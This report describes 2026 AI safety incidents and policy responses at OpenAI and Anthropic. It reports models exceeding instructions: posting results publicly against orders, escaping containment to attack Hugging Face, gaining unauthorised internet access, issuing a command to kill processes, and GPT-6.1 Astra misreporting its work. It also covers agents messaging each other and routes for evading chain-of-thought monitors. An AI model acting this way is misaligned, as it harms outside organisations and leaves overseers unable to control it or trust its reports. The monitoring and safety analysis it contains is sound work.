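The first of these restrictions applied to a model that OpenAI had trained to work on hard problems for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff told the model to post its results only to an internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model spent an hour finding a way to do so. Other researchers had copied its method before OpenAI could withdraw the post.

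OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into tests. It also found that the model became worse at retaining instructions as a session went on, and trained it to retain them for longer. A new monitor tracked each session as a whole, because steps that look harmless individually can lead to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems slightly too lenient for one of the misses, a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which had no effect because it timed out.

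OpenAI presented the episode as a success for iterative deployment, because it had restricted the model to a few employees, noticed the problems and fixed them before expanding access. But it published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation behind that attack lacked the monitoring that OpenAI had learned to use when its staff worked with a persistent model.

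### Two weeks in August

After discovering the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns, which is true only if the earlier restriction of the long-horizon model doesn't count as a pause in development.

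OpenAI said the hold on its largest run was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The company continued training on a smaller scale to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. This was a reasonable use of the pause, since a developer that stops everything learns little about whether it is safe to restart.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced this on 1 September, saying that the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The announcement did not give a test result or other measure that the run had needed to meet, so outsiders could see that OpenAI had made changes but could not judge whether they were enough.

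They did not prevent another breach on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and queried a public chatbot. It did far less damage than the agents had done in July. OpenAI had taken about a week to discover the July attack, according to Fortune (2026). This time, its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

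### How the September pause ended

OpenAI responded to this smaller incident with a broader halt. Besides stopping the affected run, it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. In other incidents that had come to light, OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

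Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. The company fixed these, improved its systems for monitoring and shutdown, and cut frontier training off from the live internet.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said its testing had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The standard may still be good enough if someone can stop the model quickly, but it makes safety depend on the monitors as well as on the barriers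 that keep agents offline.

The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details. One flaw its agents found was in Brotli, a tool that much of the web uses to compress data, and attackers could have exploited the flaw before Brotli's maintainers released a fix. But OpenAI could have announced the restart without mentioning Brotli. Because it waited three weeks, nobody outside the company could question the decision before the models were running again.

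### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was not part of the September pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the interview and credits OpenAI for both the decision and announcing it openly.

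OpenAI's decision to hold back a nearly finished model because of bad test results comes closer than anything else it did in 2026 to being evidence against the theory that its warnings are hype. Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5 at the time, and OpenAI was still holding the model back seven weeks later. But GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale less than a month before the decision, so customers could still buy a very strong OpenAI model. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, OpenAI might have cancelled the release even without concern about catastrophe.

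### Reading what a model writes to itself

OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring further than any other change. A modern model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and a monitor can read both the reasoning and the actions that follow. OpenAI's small detectors pass suspicious cases to other models that read both. An investigating agent can then read the whole record and decide whether to alert a person.

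Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and most staff use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor the evaluations that led to the attack. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By 18 November, after both pauses had ended, OpenAI said it monitored every internal deployment that uses tools.

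OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the July attack. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors' ability to spot that kind of behaviour. The quick alert in September is better evidence, because the incident was new and nobody had staged it.

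METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers also found gaps, including ways agents could have kept some of their activity from the monitors. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent activity from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

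Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while models write down what they are really doing. The agents in July did so openly, and some questioned in writing whether the attack was allowed. A model that learned to leave such thoughts out would be much harder to catch, and training can teach this. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalizes the model for planning to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning the plan. OpenAI's training guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A monitor that is good enough for Astra may not be good enough for its successors.

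Catching a problem also helps only if someone can stop it in time. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in August, and has since built a central control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of the order. That shortens the last step, but a person still has to decide to give the order unless it is automatic.

OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. This is harder to assess than the monitoring, because the company did not announce how many people moved or for how long. In 2023 it promised its Superalignment team a specific share of computing power but, according to people who knew the team, did not deliver it. The staffing commitment would be even easier to let lapse because it has no number attached. The new incident procedures are more likely to last, since they specify which teams must respond,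 who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Safety cases before training

The most ambitious change is OpenAI's position that a safety case, a written argument with evidence that something is safe enough, should come before a frontier training run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case before some releases, but the research model behind the July attack was still far from release.

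One assessment now under way at OpenAI gives an idea of how such an argument works. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, is checking four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- If it did, its reasoning would give it away.

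Setting out the argument like this lets a critic attack a particular step and shows how the steps depend on each other. If the last claim is false, the third is much weaker, because a model that hid its attempts would look the same as one that made none.

Under an if-then commitment, a company has to act once a test suggests danger. Under a safety case, it has to argue that a training run is safe before starting it, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. Anthropic accepted a similar burden of proof when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but that decision was about which safeguards to add before release. Requiring a safety case before training could prevent some harm that rules applied at release would be too late to stop.

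OpenAI published its first guidelines, which apply only to reinforcement learning, on 29 September. They cover three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The developer reviews its training tasks and penalises models that exploit them, so that training doesn't reward bad behaviour. It repeatedly tries to break the environments that contain the model, and it monitors the run with a system that can pause it automatically. The guidelines also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and watching for models that realise they are being tested.

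In the same guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Training resumed two days later, so the restarted runs almost certainly did not have safety cases that met the standard OpenAI was still working towards. By November, the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release.

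Even a careful safety case can be wrong. Before its agents escaped from their environment in July, OpenAI had tested that environment and considered it sound. A safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests. It would not have included the flaws that the agents used, because nobody at OpenAI knew about them. Safety cases help most when the argument still holds if any single part fails, which is why OpenAI now combines containment with monitoring.

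### The critics and the cost

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to InfoCom, it also says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. These claims are plausible, but the company has not published how much revenue it lost or how far its next models fell behind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pauses were a serious sacrifice.

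Sceptics could also see the pauses as convenient. OpenAI began selling Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September demand for the model was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is short of computers loses less by halting some of its training, since it can use the machines to serve customers. This could have reduced OpenAI's losses from the September pause, but it does not explain the August one, which OpenAI had announced more than two weeks before Astra went on sale.

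The complaint about late disclosure is stronger. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and getting unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this behaviour meant, and evaluations resumed. The public heard about the early signs on 26 August. OpenAI admits that some should have led to an earlier response. Once it had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, it notified the company and disclosed its involvement the next day, so it was slow to recognise the problem rather than to report it. By late October, a review of its models' activity had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Any organisation that did not hear until the review had been unable to check its own systems in the meantime.

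The security researcher Sean Heelan objects to the assumption behind the pauses, which is that OpenAI's reinforcement learning must go ahead. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other people's systems, rather than just try to minimize incidents. If that makes it hard to train well, he thinks that is OpenAI's problem. Mowshowitz would tolerate some risk if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if a mistake could be catastrophic. Probably no company whose software can reach a network can give the guarantee Heelan wants. But he is right that the businesses exposed to the risk never agreed to it, and a pause after each incident does not give them a say in the next run.

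OpenAI also decides for itself when to pause and when it has done enough to resume. Under the September guidelines, three employees approve a run: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the wider process. Mowshowitz would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto over training. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

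On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will first examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The agreements are an improvement on the July review. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose what it had removed. Apollo's terms let it explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised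 in September.

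## Proposals to slow frontier development, July to November 2026

OpenAI's pauses in August and September stopped only its own work and ended when it judged that it had done enough. During those months, people inside the industry began to argue that every frontier developer should slow down. They called this pacing, meaning that developers would keep building models but hold back the growth of capability until safeguards caught up. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

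### A letter from employees

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Slower development could reduce the value of their shares, a risk that probably didn't apply to most signatories of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed, said in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one. That would be a slowdown only if progress would otherwise speed up enormously, as it might once AI systems do most of the research. Until then, a company could stay within Ball's limit without changing anything.

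Another person in the same discussion said they had no idea how to impose or measure a speed limit, but thought a pause raised much the same questions. A third compared pacing to telling children on 19 December, with the presents already under the tree, to wait until February. The later proposals dealt mostly with how to measure and enforce the limit.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) brought the idea to a much larger audience on 12 September. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said how to use the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world, so using them to study misaligned agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how training goes wrong. He believed that an extra year or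 two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not explain how he arrived at this time range, but readers will be able to check by September 2027 whether it was right.

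He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
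3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. It planned to give the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Competitors who agree to hold back their products, as the second step requires, may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei suggested that the US government might grant waivers. In the meantime, he wanted companies to develop voluntary standards together, which he expected to go better with evaluators in place to verify them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

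Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support committed them to little at that stage, because only the first step required a company to act on its own.

### The White House accord

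President Trump rejected slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei later credited it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation. Altman pointed out that the signatories had agreed to establish standards and best practices.

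The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Five of the six companies had also accepted the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, which they kept unevenly. The companies did not agree to limit how fast they develop models, though auditors and board committees could make such a limit easier to verify.

### Pachocki's measure of intelligence

A speed limit needs a speedometer. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The score depends on the probabilities p1 to pn that it gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

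perplexity = 1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has three words, each one token, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

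OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which is also what pre-training is designed to reduce. In the example, the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The table converts the published scores into the typical probability a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this score |
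|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which nobody can yet name |

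Pachocki fears that pre-training research will soon leap forward as he saw happen in mathematics, where models suddenly began solving problems that people had worked on for years. He wrote that AI might find a series of fundamental improvements to pre-training as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

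He did not say where the limit should be. Reuters also noted that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### What perplexity misses

Laboratories cannot compare their scores directly, partly because they split text into tokens differently. For example, two models might both give the whole passage above a probability of 1/64. If one splits it into three tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two longer tokens, its perplexity is 8, the square root of 64, although it predicted the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides a model's total uncertainty by the length of the text and so removes this difference.

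Scores also depend on the test text. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which other companies generally cannot see, and a model trained on a lot of code will predict code better than an equally intelligent one that wasn't. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An industry standard would need a shared test set that nobody had trained on.

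Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training, which would be a serious weakness in a speed limit. A model that reasons at length before answering can solve far harder problems, but the reasoning does not change the base model's score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. A regulator relying only on perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had barely advanced between 2023 and late 2025, even though reasoning models transformed the industry in that period. A company that reached a perplexity limit could also keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

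Pachocki concedes most of this, and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that score, smaller and smaller improvements would correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The objection is correct but matters less here, since a model can be dangerous without being accurate about everything.

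A harder problem is predicting which abilities will appear at a given score. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the graph. Anyone who chose a limit of 0.70, for example, would be guessing that the danger lies above it.

Perplexity still has a clear advantage over counting computing power because it immediately reflects better pre-training methods. A limit on computing power would miss such gains, and much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, as a METR employee argued in a personal post. OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by publishing the scores, and several METR staff praised it for doing so. The scores are more useful for tracking one company's progress over time than for setting a common limit.

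### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel that turned from voluntary steps to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises in full:

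1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties with a government licence, test and audit the models. The authorities can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
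4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first two principles would extend regulation to the period before release, when the incidents of 2026 happened. Most earlier rules, including the companies' own frameworks, had focused on release.

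Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, making a federal law "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He would keep companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every regulation. Both positions are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a federal law mainly to protect itself, because an industry seeking protection usually asks Congress to override state laws and limit its liability.

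### How a waiting period would work

Amodei distinguishes ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter training data, from full recursive self-improvement with no people involved. He thinks today's models are not capable of full recursive self-improvement but may be soon, and that no company should let them do it. It is difficult to draw a line between ordinary research use and recursive self-improvement.

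Amodei proposes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities. During that period, people would study the model, and the company would not be allowed to use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend the delay substantially. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from accelerating.

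The comparison is apt because the wait would have the most effect when the loop runs fastest. A company that takes six months to build each model could continue its research with older models during the wait and might lose little time. But if AI could build a successor in a day, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to about two dozen.

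Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much this would delay AI progress. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the group's model, a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

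### Blocking unsafe models or capping computing power

For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers blocks that depend on a developer's safeguards over a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. This fits his view that risk depends on how a company builds a model. Under his rule, a developer with better safeguards could move ahead sooner, which would reward investing in them. A cap would treat careful and reckless developers alike, and it would do less to slow a company that found more efficient methods.

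Lifland favours caps for now. An agency can measure computing power without judging whether a model is safe. Blocks require that judgement, and he thinks disputes over it are unavoidable given the current state of the science. The companies' experience supports him. Anthropic could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and before OpenAI's agents escaped from their environment in July, the company had tested it and considered it sound. A government examiner would have to rely on similar evidence, and would face a company with billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

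Safeguard-based blocks are therefore better if someone can reliably judge safeguards. Until someone can, a cap is better, though a government could use both.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published theirs, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it was too far beyond their understanding. Amodei's principles concern whether a model is safe enough, whereas these limits could hold back a model that had passed every safety test.

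Their second principle is that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours basing these thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations, and wants the criteria for passing the first one to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Perplexity suits the second principle better than the first, because it can be used to compare models with each other but does not show how far a model exceeds people.

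In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that it was not a natural position for him. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. This is a strong statement of principle, but it leaves OpenAI to decide whether the condition applies, as does the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival.

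The two companies differ most over who should enforce a limit. OpenAI relies on standards that developers agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei wants a law because he does not think the public should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But he welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common one, so the two plans could be combined, with developers supplying the measurements and a government agency enforcing the limit.

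### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic also announced several measures of its own. The six-week period in these measures applies only to pre-training, though press reports have sometimes described the measures together as a six-week release delay.

| Activity | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | Moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks |
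| General release of new frontier models | Paused until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Put off full deployment to its staff |
| Research on future models | Began a trial in which a new model that advances the frontier cannot help with this work for 14 days after training, except on safety and security |
| Outside assessment | Agreed in October to admit METR |

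Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so the delay went beyond what its policy promised. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety and security by January. He has not said publicly how he will judge that progress, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic restarts because the work is finished or because it is in a hurry.

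The company had moved dozens of technical staff to security, safeguards and alignment, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began to require highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure can't be interpreted without knowing how serious the issues were.

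Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both may be right, because Anthropic is continuing its research on a smaller scale, and the run that starts in January can use methods that were not ready in November. The company may lose sales by finishing late, but its capabilities fall behind by much less than six weeks. Under the same model, if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of most white-collar work about four weeks later.

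After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. Anthropic had reported in September that its own measures showed no sustained doubling, and METR's estimate gives outsiders a reason to question that. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for AI research, which concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole.

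### The share sale and the new models

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. It raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some readers had already dismissed the September essay as marketing for the offering.

Mowshowitz found a more awkward statement in Anthropic's prospectus, which says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such sentences to protect a company from lawsuits, and Amodei had always said that pacing required others to take part. Still, Anthropic gave investors and the public rather different impressions of how the call applied to the company. Mowshowitz also suggests that securities rules make it risky for Anthropic to publish perplexity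 scores before a quiet period ends on 14 December.

Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, but rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced to close at $106.45. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies. Investors noticed that remark, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

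Developers had meanwhile kept selling new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. In early November *The Washington Post* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Amodei had distinguished pacing from a halt, so the releases did not contradict his position. But until late November there was little outward sign of slower development at Anthropic, apart from its temporary halts after the summer's security incidents.

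### Slowing down while others do not

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel that their employers are trapped in this competition and that continuing their own work may help cause enormous harm.

Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The best argument for making embedded evaluators compulsory is that each company could then learn whether the others met comparable standards. OpenAI lacked that information when it paused in September.

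The political obstacle is at least as large. Trump wants the United States to win the AI race. In September, Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. That argument holds if every company can be trusted to hold back a dangerous model, but a company that sees no danger will not hold anything back, and its competitors have to take that into account.

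Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator instead. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. His first point is a fair warning about the power to block training inside a company, though Amodei has partly anticipated it by asking for a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The second point is less convincing because the law would apply only at or near the frontier and would not affect most start-ups.

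### China and the length of the lead

Amodei wants to gain a year or two for safety research, but he says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The main difficulty is that if only the Americans slowed down, they would lose their lead before the research was done. He therefore proposes to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models, while seeking an agreement on safety.

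These aims conflict because export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also give China a reason to see any talk of a shared slowdown as a trick. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel could help them handle an emergency, but it does not limit what either side builds.

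Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

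Mowshowitz doubts all three reasons. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, since the answer would distinguish Amodei's fear of China from his confidence in the technology. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would learn this.

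Mowshowitz considers the proposed law too weak as well, although he supports its treatment of liability and the states. A company could write a risk assessment that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic keeps one framework for California's law and a separate one that it treats as its real policy. The leading developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change nothing unless a bad result had consequences. The power to block models that Amodei proposes would supply those consequences, but only if the agency had the expertise and independence to use it. Mowshowitz also thinks the companies have limited the embedded evaluators' access partly to protect trade secrets.
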